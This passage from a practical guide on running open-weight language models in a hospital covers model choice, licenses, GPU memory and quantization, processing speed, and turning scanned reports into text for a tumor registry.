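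The most likely explanation is that developers prepare for public tests. The questions circulate on the web and get into training data unless someone filters them out. Developers can also train on imitations of the test, which Cloutier and colleagues say is easy to do. Developers of hosted models can do the same, so this lengthens the lag on private tests only if developers of open-weight models do it more. They may well do so, since they have fewer business customers to learn from and depend more on published scores to attract attention, but nobody has shown this directly.

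Cloutier and colleagues prefer Claude Fable 5 to Moonshot's Kimi K3 for their own daily work, even though Kimi K3 scores higher on the benchmarks they chose. Part of the reason is the software Anthropic has built around Fable 5.

Some of the difference may come from how people run private tests. To keep the questions secret, testers avoid the developer's own service and run an open-weight model through another company that promises not to store any data. Mistakes in that company's setup can slightly lower the model's score without anyone noticing. Some developers of hosted models may also have had an advantage on private tests. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and the makers of ARC-AGI had to send their puzzles through the providers' services to test hosted models. Either could have let hosted models reach high scores sooner than their ability alone would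 have allowed.

The true lag on unfamiliar work is probably between the two ranges. For a hospital, the private figure is the safer assumption for any hard task, because no developer has practiced on the hospital's own letters and reports.

### Models that fit on one graphics card

The general lag of three months is for the largest open-weight models. One of these, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters, a hundred times as many as a model that fits on a gaming card. Small clinics and housing charities with one workstation can't run it, so the three-month figure doesn't apply to them.

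In August 2025, Epoch AI found a lag of 6 to 12 months between frontier models and those that run on a single NVIDIA RTX 5090, a top gaming card that then cost less than $2,500. One model that runs on the card is a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that Alibaba released on July 29, 2025. It matched a hosted model from six months earlier on the Artificial Analysis index, and one from nearly eight months earlier on a benchmark of graduate-level science questions. Epoch AI said the lag in real use may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks.

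There seems to be no newer measurement of this kind, but Epoch AI's data from May 2026 allow a rough check. Qwen 3.5 35B, an open-weight model that fits on such a card after quantization, came out in February 2026, and its hosted version scored 144.9 points. OpenAI's o3, which scored 147.3, came out a little over ten months earlier. This is only one model and the margin of error is wide, but the result is consistent with the older range.

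If the range still holds, a single card at the end of 2026 can run a model about as good as the best hosted models of late 2025 or early 2026. Many published studies of medical extraction, including the Lausanne study, tested much weaker models, often from 2024 or early 2025, so poor results from that period are a reason to test a current small model before ruling small models out.

### Which models to consider in late 2026

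The table groups some leading open-weight models by the hardware they need.

| Hardware | Model | Developer | Weights published | Parameters | License |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One consumer card | Qwen3.8-27B | Alibaba, China | August 2026 | 27B | Apache 2.0 |
| One consumer card | Gemma 4 31B | Google, US | April 2026 | 31B | Apache 2.0 |
| One consumer card | gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI, US | August 2025 | 22B | Apache 2.0 |
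| One server | gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI, US | August 2025 | About 120B | Apache 2.0 |
| One server | Qwen 3.5 397B | Alibaba, China | February 2026 | 397B | Apache 2.0 |
| One server | Inkling | Thinking Machines, US | July 2026 | 975B | Apache 2.0 |
| One server | Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot, China | April 2026 | About 1,000B | Unrestricted, by Epoch AI's classification |
| Several servers | Kimi K3 | Moonshot, China | July 2026 | 2,800B | Moonshot's own, with a revenue condition |

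There is no sharp division between models that need one server and models that need several. Hokkaido runs Kimi K2.6, which has about a trillion parameters, on one machine with eight GPUs, and other models of that size would probably fit on a similar machine. Two of these are newer than anything in the table. The French company Mistral published the weights of Mistral Large 4 in October 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Amazon published Ergo on December 1, and Raschka ranks it as the best American open-weight model, 177 days behind the hosted frontier. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, leads the open-weight models overall.

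Qwen3.8-27B is the obvious first candidate for a single graphics card. It accepts both images and text. EconoTimes' *Qwen3.8-27B Reached No. 1 in Hugging Face’s Most-Liked Ranking* (2026) reports that it came out on August 14 and was the most-liked model on Hugging Face a month later. Likes measure popularity among developers, many of whom want a coding assistant, so they are weak evidence of how well the model reads a pathology report in Hungarian.

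#### What the licenses allow

The Apache 2.0 and MIT licenses let anyone use, change and sell a model as long as they keep the license notice. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's models use MIT. Other developers write their own terms, and *Open Language Models*, a Harvard lecture (Lambert, 2026), lists the main conditions. Kimi K3 requires a separate agreement above $20 million in revenue, but only from companies that sell access to the model, so a hospital that runs it for its own staff doesn't need one. The condition for MiniMax M3 also starts at $20 million a year, and Lambert doesn't list the same exception for it. Almost any hospital has more revenue than that, so it should have a lawyer read the M3 license.

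License terms can change from one version to the next. GLM-5.2 has an MIT license, but its successor, GLM-5.3, requires a security review from companies above $10 billion. Google's terms for the first three generations of Gemma let it restrict use remotely, but Gemma 4 has no such clause. Lambert notes that courts have not yet tested most of these custom terms.

Mozilla checked sixteen notable open-weight releases and found that none came with the full recipe for its training data. An organization that needs to know what data a model was trained on, for example to follow the European Data Protection Board's advice on unlawfully processed data, has fewer models to choose from. The American nonprofit Ai2 releases its Olmo models with their training data and code, and NVIDIA publishes much of the training data for its Nemotron models.

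#### Does the country matter?

The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and by Raschka's measure the best American one trails them by about three months. Self-hosting a Chinese model sends no data to China, but some public bodies have procurement rules about where software comes from. They can use Gemma 4, gpt-oss or Inkling from the US, or a Mistral model from France, and may lose no accuracy on an easy extraction task.

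### When the lag carries over to extraction

A general index consists largely of hard problems because strong models all do well on easy ones. Most fields in a pathology report are easy to extract by comparison. For example, if the report contains "pT2", the model has to copy it into the right field.

A formula from educational testing shows what this does to the gap. It gives the chance that a model with ability *a* solves a task of difficulty *d* as

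P = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − d))

Suppose a hosted model has one unit more ability than an open-weight one. On a task whose difficulty is halfway between their abilities, the hosted model succeeds 62% of the time and the open-weight model 38%, a gap of 24 points. On a task four units below the open-weight model's ability, they succeed 99.3% and 98.2% of the time, so the gap shrinks to about one point even though the difference in ability is the same.

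A one-point gap can still matter at scale. If the registry takes ten fields from each of 100,000 reports, then at these rates the open-weight model would get about 18,000 of the million values wrong and the hosted one about 6,700. In practice the difference would probably be smaller, because some of the remaining errors come from reports that are ambiguous or contradict themselves, and a stronger model can't fix those.

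Some evidence supports the general pattern. AISI found cyber tasks that GLM-5.2 and the hosted Claude Opus 4.6 both solved on every attempt, so on those tasks the models differed only in price. Mozilla similarly places the advantage of hosted models at tasks that take a person 8 to 12 hours, and concludes that either kind of model will do for shorter ones. Filling in a registry entry takes a person a few minutes. However, Mozilla's task lengths are those at which a model succeeds about half the time, and registry entries need to be right far more often than that.

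The chief executive of DevRev, which makes customer-support software, also told Gillin (2026), in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*, that open-weight and frontier models get "almost the same accuracy and precision" on DevRev's own benchmark of office tasks. The article gives no figures. Gillin also reports that open-weight models' share of the traffic through Vercel, a service that routes requests to many models, rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026. Many developers evidently find them good enough for the price, although that doesn't show they are equally accurate.

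The lag is likely to carry over to work that is hard for other reasons:

- The answer is spread over a long record, or two letters disagree and the model has to work out which one is later or more reliable.
- The model has to supply something that isn't in the document, such as a diagnosis code.
- The document is in a language that the developer paid little attention to.
- The input is a photo or a scan with a complicated layout. Epoch AI's lag of seven months on furniture photos is a warning here, though following an assembly is a different skill from reading a printed form.

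The registry hospital could reasonably start with a model that fits on one GPU and use a larger one only for the fields where the small one fails. A tumor's size and stage are usually stated in the text. Deciding whether a tumor is a recurrence may require reading three earlier reports, and a hosted model or a much larger open-weight one could be noticeably better at that.

### Will new open-weight models keep coming?

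A downloaded model keeps working, but future improvements depend on a small number of companies, most of them Chinese, that give away expensive products.

One threat to the supply of open-weight models is a dispute over distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. OpenAI and Anthropic have both accused Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, of distilling their models. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but both companies' terms restrict its use for building competitors.

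The dispute's effect on the supply of open-weight models depends on how much Chinese progress comes from distillation, which outsiders can't easily measure. If most of it does and American companies find a way to stop distillation, the lag would probably grow. If not, Chinese developers would still have their own research and the published work of others. Cloutier and colleagues think that rivals always work out a new method eventually and that distillation only speeds this up.

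Governments could also restrict the models themselves. Mozilla reports that the US government debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A future ban on Chinese models could stop an American hospital from using a working system, which is a reason to test an American or European model alongside the first choice.

Developers can also choose not to release the weights of their best models. Epoch AI lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through a hosted service, although Alibaba publishes many smaller Qwen models. Meta, whose Llama models were long the best-known open-weight family, offered its Muse Spark model only as a hosted service in April 2026. By October, Lambert listed an open version with a revenue condition and an acceptable-use policy. Companies change their release policies within months, so a plan that depends on a particular developer's next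 large model is risky.

Small organizations have less to fear than large ones if developers stop releasing model weights. Alibaba has held back large models but published small ones, which fit on a single card. Google and OpenAI have also published small models while keeping their flagships private. Even if every developer stopped, the registry hospital could keep extracting tumor stages with its current model, because the task would not get harder.

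It makes sense to save the weights and license when downloading a model, because its page can later change or disappear. Most people get both from Hugging Face, which NVIDIA agreed to buy in September 2026.

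## Size the hardware

A machine's memory capacity determines which models it can run, and how long they take depends on the speed of its memory and processor. A model with 32 billion parameters needs about 43 GB of memory to process ten of the registry's reports at once. At the speed Posta and colleagues measured for such a model, processing all 100,000 reports would take about 40 hours.

### How much memory a model needs

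Graphics cards have their own fast memory, and a model runs best when everything it needs fits there. The largest item is usually the weights:

weights in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A 32B model therefore takes 64 GB at 16 bits, 32 GB at 8 bits and 16 GB at 4 bits. Most developers publish at 16 bits. Real files are somewhat larger. *Qwen_Qwen3-32B-GGUF*, by bartowski, offers ready-made copies of an Alibaba model with 32.8 billion parameters. The 16-bit file is 65.5 GB, the 8-bit file is 34.8 GB and the default 4-bit file is 19.8 GB. The 4-bit file is about a fifth larger than the formula predicts because it also holds scaling factors and keeps some parameters at higher precision.

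Most of the remaining memory goes to the attention cache. For each new token, the model calculates how strongly it relates to every earlier token. To avoid repeating work, it stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every token in every layer (a layer is one of the processing steps that a token passes through). The cache grows with each token of each document in progress:

cache in bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number

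The 2 stands for the key and the value. Heads are parallel parts of a layer, and the head dimension is the length of the list each one stores. The layer count, head count and head dimension are in the model's configuration file, usually called config.json. One such file on Hugging Face, with the layout of Qwen3-32B, lists 64 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head dimension of 128. At 16 bits (2 bytes) per number, each token takes 2 × 64 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 262,144 bytes. A 4,000-token report takes about 1 GB, and ten take about 10 GB.

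The cache size depends on the 8 key-value heads listed in this file. Using the 64 attention heads instead makes the estimate eight times too large. The head dimension is 128, but a common shortcut calculates it by dividing the hidden size by the number of attention heads. Here that gives 5,120 ÷ 64 = 80, which makes the estimate more than a third too low.

At 8 bits, the weights and the cache for ten reports take up about 43 GB. CIDER, a system built by Posta and colleagues, runs an 8-bit 32B Qwen model on NVIDIA A40 cards, which have 48 GB each. One card would have just enough memory, although the team doesn't state how many it used.

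It makes sense to leave more memory free than that. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) reports peak memory for 14 models given whole patient records of up to 26,739 tokens. Llama-3.1-70B's peak was about 16 GB higher for the most demanding question than for the least demanding, roughly twice what the cache formula gives for that model. The rest was probably temporary working memory, which varies with the software.

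If the cache fills up, new documents have to wait, or the software drops a half-finished one and restarts it later. Total speed can then collapse. For *How many devs can you fit on a GPU?*, the Belgian research institute imec ran coding tasks on several machines in July 2026. On two of them, output fell sharply once simultaneous sessions passed 48 or 64. The institute attributes this to the serving software's default settings and the amount of usable cache. An organization can avoid the slowdown by calculating how many documents fit in the cache and processing no more than that at once.

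### What quantization costs in accuracy

Quantization rounds each parameter to one of a small set of values. If the parameters in a group lie between −1 and 1, 8 bits give 256 possible values about 0.008 apart, while 4 bits give 16 values about 0.13 apart. The simplest method rounds each parameter to the nearest value. GPTQ and AWQ use sample text to choose the rounding so that the model's calculations change as little as possible. Another 4-bit method, NF4, spaces the values unevenly, with more of them near zero, where most parameters lie.

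Saukkoriipi and colleagues tested the effect on long documents, using 1,664 questions about the records of 183 breast cancer patients. *Quantized Large Language Models in Biomedical Natural Language Processing* (Zhan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested it on extraction and other tasks. The table gives some of their results.

| Study | Task | Model | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
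| Zhan and colleagues | Finding chemical names (F1) | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.842 | 0.828 | 0.833 |
| Same | Finding chemical names (F1) | Phi-4 (14B) | 0.656 | 0.663 | 0.653 |
| Same | Finding disease names (F1) | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.413 | 0.402 | 0.357 |
| Saukkoriipi and colleagues | Questions about long records (accuracy) | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 95.1% | 94.5% | 94.1% |
| Same | Same | Gemma-3-27B | 92.7% | 92.6% | 92.5% |
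| Same | Same | Llama-3.1-70B | 95.3% | 65.1% | 92.1% |
| Same | Same | Llama-3.1-8B | 79.9% | 79.3% | 72.6% |
| Same | Same | Qwen3-4B | 91.1% | 91.5% | 85.3% |

In most rows, running the model at 8 bits barely lowers the score. Llama-3.1-70B is the exception, and a related model, R1-Distill-Llama-70B, fell even further, from 94.8% to 11.2%. Both did far better at 4 bits, so coarse rounding can't be the cause.

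Lazem and Teahan (2026), in *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?*, found that LLM.int8(), a common 8-bit method, produced garbage on two 70B models of the Llama 3 family because it converts intermediate results to a number format that doesn't work for them. The drops in the Finnish study probably have a similar cause. Plain 8-bit rounding hardly affected any of the eleven models tested. On two disease-name extraction datasets, F1 scores changed by an average of 0.005 and 0.011 in either direction. An organization can catch such a fault by running a few dozen documents through a newly quantized model before relying on it.

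The loss at 4 bits is larger and harder to predict. In the Finnish study, models with about 30 billion parameters lost at most one point, while those with 4 to 8 billion lost 0.5 to 7.3 points. Lazem and Teahan found that NF4 changed the F1 score by an average of 0.045 on both sets of texts. Qwen2.5-72B's score barely changed, but some medical models lost more than 0.1.

Twagirayezu and Mitra (2026), in *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks*, report that 7B and 8B models lost up to 19.7% of their score on a medical exam at 4 bits. The largest loss was for BioMistral-7B, which went from 21.3% of answers right to 17.1%. Guessing gets 25% on the exam's four-option questions, so the model couldn't do the exam at either precision. Llama-3.1-8B's 23% loss on open-ended health conversations is more concerning, although the models graded their own answers there.

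*Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 76 quantized configurations and found that the loss from quantization depended on the model's size, the method and the task as well as the number of bits. In *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026), Qwen3-32B's performance dropped substantially with plain 4-bit rounding, and GPTQ generally did less damage than the other methods. But *Towards Green AI* (2026) found AWQ the most robust of several 4-bit methods and GPTQ among those with substantial losses, so no method is reliably the best.

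Accuracy drops sharply below 4 bits per weight. In *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B solved 57% of a set of school mathematics problems at 16 bits, 51% at 4 bits, 10% at 3 bits and 1% at 2 bits.

An average can also hide changes in individual answers. Lazem and Teahan had models accept or reject facts extracted from patient descriptions, and built a procedure to select the answers for which the 4-bit model could safely replace its 16-bit original. Overall, the two versions disagreed on fewer than 5% of the selected answers, but for one model, OpenBioLLM-70B, they disagreed on 17.4% of the rejections. In a registry, similar errors could concentrate in one field, such as tumor stage, while the average across fields still looked acceptable.

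For a fixed amount of memory, a larger model at 4 bits usually seems better than a smaller one at 16 bits. In the Finnish study, Qwen3-30B-A3B at 4 bits got 94.1% right using at most 20.5 GB, while Llama-3.1-8B at 16 bits got 79.9% right using up to 22.7 GB. Using 8 bits is safer if the model fits. These studies mostly tested models from 2024 and 2025, so a hospital should repeat the comparison for whichever model it picks.

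### Why writing speed depends on memory bandwidth

A model reads and writes at very different speeds. Reading is limited by how fast the processor can calculate, and writing by how fast it can fetch data from memory, as Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Overloaded to Guaranteed*, explain. When the model reads a report, it processes many tokens together, so it fetches each parameter once and uses it thousands of times. When it writes, each token depends on the one before, so it has to fetch all the parameters again for every token. That sets a ceiling for a single document:

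tokens written per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ size of the weights

Bandwidth is the amount of data the processor can fetch from memory per second. An A40 card fetches 696 GB per second, so with 33 GB of weights it can generate at most 21 tokens per second. CIDER's typical 63-token answer would take at least three seconds. Processing ten documents at once takes less than ten times as long, because one pass through the weights can produce the next token for all of them.

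By this formula, quantization should also speed up writing because there is less to fetch, but the actual effect depends on the software. In Zhan and colleagues' test, Qwen2.5-72B took 6.8 seconds per text to find chemical names at full precision, 17.8 at 8 bits and 7.7 at 4 bits. They think this is probably because their software converted the parameters back to higher precision before each calculation. Newer cards can calculate directly in some 8-bit and 4-bit formats, which avoids the conversion.

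#### Mixture-of-experts models

Most large open-weight models are now mixtures of experts. Much of each layer is divided into blocks called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. Model names often give both the total number of parameters and the number used per token, so Qwen3-30B-A3B has about 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion for each token.

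Using only some experts for each token speeds up text generation but doesn't save memory, because the next token may need different experts and all of them have to stay in memory. NVIDIA's *Qwen3.5-397B-A17B* (2026) describes a model that uses 17 billion of its 397 billion parameters per token. At 8 bits, its weights need about 400 GB, but it reads only about 17 GB of them for each token, half as much as a dense 32B model.

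In the Finnish study, Qwen3-30B-A3B and the dense Gemma-3-27B both needed more than 50 GB at 16 bits, which allows a rough comparison of their speed. On the slowest question, Qwen took 8.9 seconds and Gemma took 16.6. Gemma was faster on the fastest question, at 0.7 seconds to Qwen's 2.7.

A larger model doesn't always need a larger cache. Only 15 of the 60 layers in Qwen3.5-397B keep a full attention cache, with 2 key-value heads of dimension 256. The other layers compress the preceding text into a fixed-size summary. A 4,000-token report takes about 0.12 GB of cache in this model, compared with 1 GB in the 32B model.

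### Which machine to buy

The table compares common machines. The last column gives the speed calculated with the writing formula for a 32B dense model at 8 bits on a single card or desktop. Real speeds will be lower.

| Machine | Memory | Price | Writing ceiling, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer card (NVIDIA RTX 5090) | 32 GB | Under $2,500 in August 2025 | Doesn't fit; 90 at 4 bits |
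| Workstation card (NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000) | 96 GB | About $8,500 in 2025 | 55 |
| Shared-memory desktop (NVIDIA DGX Spark) | 128 GB | $3,999 in October 2025 | 8 |
| Shared-memory desktop (Mac Studio, M3 Ultra) | 512 GB | About $9,500 in March 2025 | 25 |
| Data-center card (NVIDIA H200) | 141 GB | About $40,000 in July 2026 | 150 |
| Server with four H200 cards | 564 GB | About $160,000 in July 2026 | 150 per card |
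| Server with eight B200 cards | 1,440 GB | About $360,000 in July 2026 | 240 per card |

The July 2026 prices are derived from imec's costs per test run, which spread the purchase price over five years and exclude power and maintenance. imec's rental figures come to about $3.50 an hour for one H200, $14 for four H200s and $42 for eight B200s. Zhang and colleagues put a server with four A100s, a card from 2020, at about $150,000, so an older server isn't necessarily cheap. The consumer and workstation cards also need a host computer.

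A consumer card suits a small clinic. A 32B model at 4 bits leaves about 12 GB free on the RTX 5090, enough for about eight reports at once. The newer Qwen3.8-27B is somewhat smaller. Its weights take up 55.6 GB at 16 bits, according to NVIDIA's *Qwen3.8-27B*, or about 28 GB at 8 bits. The 8-bit version would fit on the card but leave almost no room for documents, so this model also needs either 4 bits or a bigger card.

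In shared-memory desktops, the processor and the graphics chip share one large pool of memory. These machines hold big models cheaply but run them slowly. imec ran the same 35B mixture-of-experts model on a DGX Spark and on an H200, which have nearly the same amount of memory. The H200 produced at least 30 times as many tokens per second, and the Spark began to time out with more than one or two simultaneous users. The H200's memory bandwidth is only about 18 times higher, so the rest of the difference probably comes from its faster processor. Processor speed matters for coding agents and for extraction because both read a lot of text.

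A workstation card would suit the registry hospital. Its memory can hold the 32B model at 8 bits and about 50 reports, although fewer reports would probably keep the processor fully busy. A data-center card makes more sense if many clinicians will also use the system during the day.

#### The memory shortage

AI data centers have bought so many memory chips that the chips became scarce in 2026 and computer prices rose. The 2025 prices in the table are therefore probably too low now. The increase is likely to be largest for shared-memory desktops, because memory makes up a large part of their price. A hospital should get a current quote and a delivery date before it settles on a model.

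The shortage also makes quantization more valuable. At 2025 prices, fitting a model on a 32 GB card instead of a 96 GB one saved about $6,000, and the saving is probably larger now. Quantization is still not worth it if the 4-bit model gets a few thousand more tumor stages wrong.

### What a trillion parameters would need

The formula gives 2,000 GB for a trillion parameters at 16 bits, 1,000 GB at 8 bits and 500 GB at 4 bits. The 4-bit figure is too low in practice. Peng, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents*, ran the 753-billion-parameter GLM-5.2 at 4 bits, and its weights took about 465 GB, nearly a quarter more than the formula gives. At that ratio, a trillion parameters would take about 620 GB.

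Peng and colleagues ran GLM-5.2 on four cards of the B200 generation, and write that the unquantized version needs at least eight. Four such cards have a little over 700 GB of memory in total, which could hold a trillion-parameter model at 4 bits but would leave only about 100 GB for the cache and working memory. Eight cards leave more room, and Hokkaido University Hospital uses eight for Kimi K2.6. At imec's July prices, a server with eight B200s costs about $360,000. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would take about 1,700 GB at 4 bits, so it needs more than one such server.

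Even on that hardware, the largest models are slow when many people use them. On eight B200s, GLM-5.2 reached its limit at about 16 simultaneous coding sessions, generating about 175 tokens per second in total. With eight sessions, tasks took three times as long as with a hosted Claude model.

Two Mac Studios with 512 GB each could also hold a trillion-parameter model at 4 bits per parameter, for about $19,000 at 2025 prices. Going by the table's bandwidth figures, they would suit a single researcher who can wait for output better than a hospital department.

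### From speed to hours

CIDER processed the whole set of 2,073 reports in 2,948 seconds, or 1.42 seconds per report. At that rate, 100,000 reports would take about 40 hours. Each report took 14.0 seconds on average, but the system works on up to ten at once, so multiplying 14.0 seconds by 100,000 would overestimate the total at 16 days.

Writing 63 tokens takes about three seconds at the A40's maximum speed, so it probably accounts for only a small part of the 14 seconds. The rest was most likely spent reading the reports and waiting for other reports in the queue. CIDER read about 3,000 tokens per second in total and wrote 44. A faster processor is therefore likely to help more than faster memory for this kind of job.

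The prompting method can affect processing time more than the choice of card. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (Spaanderman, Prathaban and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on medical reports, mostly using NVIDIA H100 cards. With three worked examples in the prompt, a report took 4.5 seconds on average. Generating several answers and choosing among them took 15.9 seconds. A prompt graph, which breaks the task into a chain of smaller questions, took 37.6 seconds, about eight times as long as the worked examples. If the registry's 40-hour job slowed by the same factor, it would take about two weeks.

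Adding three sample reports of 4,000 tokens each as worked examples would quadruple the length of a 4,000-token prompt. Serving software such as vLLM, which CIDER uses, can cache the text that prompts share, but only if it comes first, so the instructions and examples should go before the report.

Models that reason before answering also take longer. In the Finnish study, Llama-3.1-70B took at most 20 seconds per question, while R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a version trained to reason, took up to 153 seconds and was no more accurate. Many current models let the user switch reasoning off, which makes sense to try first for fields stated outright in the report.

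The hospital will probably run the job more than once, because someone will want another field or find a mistake in the instructions. Before each full run, it could test changes on a few hundred reports, which would take minutes at CIDER's speed.

Extraction can run at night, but clinicians who ask questions expect a quick response. Zhang and colleagues set a target of one second for a hospital's analysis assistant to show its first word. With an 8B model on one A100 card, the services with the strictest targets began to miss them above ten requests per second. If the registry hospital reserves the machine for clinicians during the day, the 40 hours of extraction fit into four ten-hour nights.

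## Turn scans and PDFs into text

Some of the registry's reports will arrive as PDFs from the laboratory system, and others as scans of letters that another hospital posted or faxed. A PDF that contains text can go almost directly to the language model that extracts the fields. Optical character recognition (OCR) software can turn a scan into text for that model, or a vision-language model can read the page image itself. Open-weight models nearly match hosted ones on sharp printed pages, but can fall far behind on blurred pages and handwriting.

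### PDFs that already contain text

A PDF exported from a word processor or laboratory system stores each character and its position on the page. A short program can copy out the characters exactly without a model, but it can get their order wrong. For example, it may list a table column by column, which puts the values far from their labels.

*VAREX* (Barzelay, Azulai and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters by giving models several versions of 1,777 US government forms filled in with invented values. Qwen3-VL 8B, an open-weight model from 2025, got 88.0% of fields exactly right from plain text, 94.4% from text padded with spaces to keep the columns aligned, 96.6% from the page image, and 97.1% from the image and aligned text together. Qwen 2.5 72B, which can't take images, got 95.9% from aligned text, so a text-only model loses little if the program keeps the layout. The forms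 were single English pages without handwriting or scanner noise, and the team left out checkboxes.

A scanned PDF may contain text, because many scanners run OCR and hide the result behind the image. That text can be full of errors, so if one picture fills the whole page, it is safer to treat the page as a scan even if it has hidden text. The check has to run page by page, since a typed letter may have a scanned attachment.

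### Two routes for a scanned page

*OmniDocBench* (2025), a test of document-reading software, describes the OCR route as a series of separate tasks. With a language model at the end, it works like this:

1. The software finds the regions of the page, such as paragraphs, tables and pictures.
2. It recognizes the characters in each region.
3. It rebuilds the tables and puts the regions in reading order. Simple OCR engines do little of this.
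4. A language model receives the text and a list of fields, and fills them in.

A vision-language model goes directly from the page image to the filled-in fields. It divides the image into a grid of small patches, converts each patch into the same kind of numbers it uses for text tokens, and writes the fields one token at a time.

A small vision-language model can also transcribe the pages in the OCR route. The 0.8-billion-parameter model in Alibaba's *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026) can transcribe a whole page, including its tables, and a larger language model can then extract the fields. The small model's weights take about 1.6 GB at 16 bits, so it can share a graphics card with the larger model.

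OCR produces text that staff can search and compare with the page. A vision-language model that extracts the fields directly produces no intermediate text to check, and its mistakes are harder to spot. Pather, Fouché and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Handwriting to Structured Data* that such a model resolves unclear characters by inferring the most plausible word from the context. A simple OCR engine may misread a smudged "T2" as "TZ", which looks wrong, while a vision-language model may write "T3", which looks normal.

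### What goes wrong on real pages

Table extraction fails when a value loses its connection to its row or column. *ParseBench-2* (Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classes swapped headers, shifted columns and misplaced decimal points as critical errors because they can mislead a reader. Claude Opus 5.5, the best hosted vision-language model tested, averaged 0.75 critical errors per page. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) gives examples from 58 models. One model changed a total from $426,370 to $420,370 although the page also gave the amount in words, and another omitted a $3,845 total from a medical bill. Every model in the *OmniDocBench* tests was less accurate on rotated tables.

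Such errors are dangerous because the field still looks right. *From Pixels to Pairs* (2026) found that OCR mistakes generally damaged the exact value more than the model's ability to find the field. If OCR turns a tumor size of "1.2 cm" into "12 cm", a language model can still find the field and return the wrong size.

A stamp often lies across a date or signature, and OCR software may mix its letters into the line underneath. OvisOCR3 can label a seal as a separate region, which helps separate it from the text but can't restore a digit hidden under the ink. Software can also transcribe crossed-out words without showing that they were crossed out. On pages with struck-through text, seven of the nine open-weight models that Doulcet and colleagues tested scored below 17 out of 100, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 93.7. In a medical record, a dose that a doctor has crossed out could then be mistaken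 for the current one.

Handwriting is harder still. In *WildHandBench* (2026), the best of 18 models scored 71.85% and people scored 77.09%. Between 63% and 79% of the models' errors came from replacing what was on the page with more likely text. In *OmniHandwritingOCR* (2026), models corrected students' mistakes while transcribing them. Open-weight models seem more prone to this kind of error. *When VLMs Trust Context* (2026) tested models on images where the context was misleading. On clear images, nine open models replaced the printed text with the conventional wording 34% of the time on average, compared with 15% for six closed models.

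Pather and colleagues tested models on South African maternity records, where staff write "NAD" for "no abnormalities detected", use number codes that the form doesn't define and squeeze notes outside the boxes. The best hosted models got about 85% of fields right on 49 real forms. The open-weight models, which had at most 7 billion parameters, scored at least 40 points below the best model on four simulated forms. When a model couldn't interpret a field, it left a blank, chose a plausible value or invented one, without ever marking the field as uncertain.

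Pages that mix languages are also difficult, because many OCR engines need to know the language in advance and misread letters that aren't in it. On *MDPBench* (2026), a set of pages in 17 languages, accuracy fell sharply on non-Latin scripts. Newer models have narrowed the gap. OvisOCR3's average scores on Latin and non-Latin scripts were only 1.5 points apart.

### A test on 100 student transcripts

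Schubert and Bießmann (August 2026) tested both routes in *Evaluating Structured Information Extraction with Open Models*, using documents much like those in a public agency's files. They took 100 real transcripts from applicants to a German master's program in data science, over 90% of whom came from Asian countries. Most transcripts were in English, three were in English and Turkish, two in German and one in English and Russian. The models had to list every computer science or mathematics course with its field, name, grade and credits. The researchers compiled the correct list of 952 rows by hand.

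The tests covered 35 configurations on a single data-center card. Thirty combined one of six OCR engines with one of five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, from 0.6 to 235 billion parameters. The other five were vision-language models from 2024 and 2025. The prompt contained examples and asked the model to check its work, but nobody tuned it for individual models. The table gives the F1 score of each vision-language model and of each OCR engine paired with the largest Qwen3, which gave every engine its highest score.

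| System | Text the OCR engine produces | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| MinerU | Whole rows, with marked table cells | 0.509 |
| PP-OCRv5 | Separate blocks | 0.324 |
| docTR | Separate blocks | 0.311 |
| PP-StructureV3 | Separate blocks, with marked table cells | 0.179 |
| Pytesseract | Whole rows | 0.151 |
| EasyOCR | Separate blocks | 0.112 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | None (takes the image) | 0.509 |
| Ministral-3 14B | None (takes the image) | 0.508 |
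| Qwen3-VL 32B | None (takes the image) | 0.487 |
| Gemma 3 27B | None (takes the image) | 0.015 |
| LLaVA 7B | None (takes the image) | 0.000 |

Only four configurations scored above 0.5, and about three quarters scored below 0.25.

#### Why MinerU kept up

Schubert and Bießmann credit MinerU's result to the structure of its output, which keeps text from the same horizontal line together and marks where each table cell begins and ends. This lets the language model match each grade to its course. Engines that put every block of text on its own line lose that connection. With MinerU, even the 4B model scored 0.427, higher than any other engine scored with a model almost sixty times larger.

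Marking cells can't fully explain MinerU's result, because PP-StructureV3 also marks them and scored only 0.179. Pytesseract kept rows together without marking cells and did no better. Perhaps a model needs both intact rows and marked cells, or MinerU may have recognized the characters and cells more accurately. The study didn't measure the engines' raw transcription separately.

#### What a score of 0.51 means

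A row counted as correct only if all four cells matched exactly, ignoring capitalization, surrounding spaces and number formats. A model that gets each cell right 85% of the time, with independent errors, gets a whole row right 0.85⁴ = 52% of the time. The best systems could therefore have had about 85% of their cells right, or fewer if errors clustered in the same rows, because a row with four wrong cells counts as one failure.

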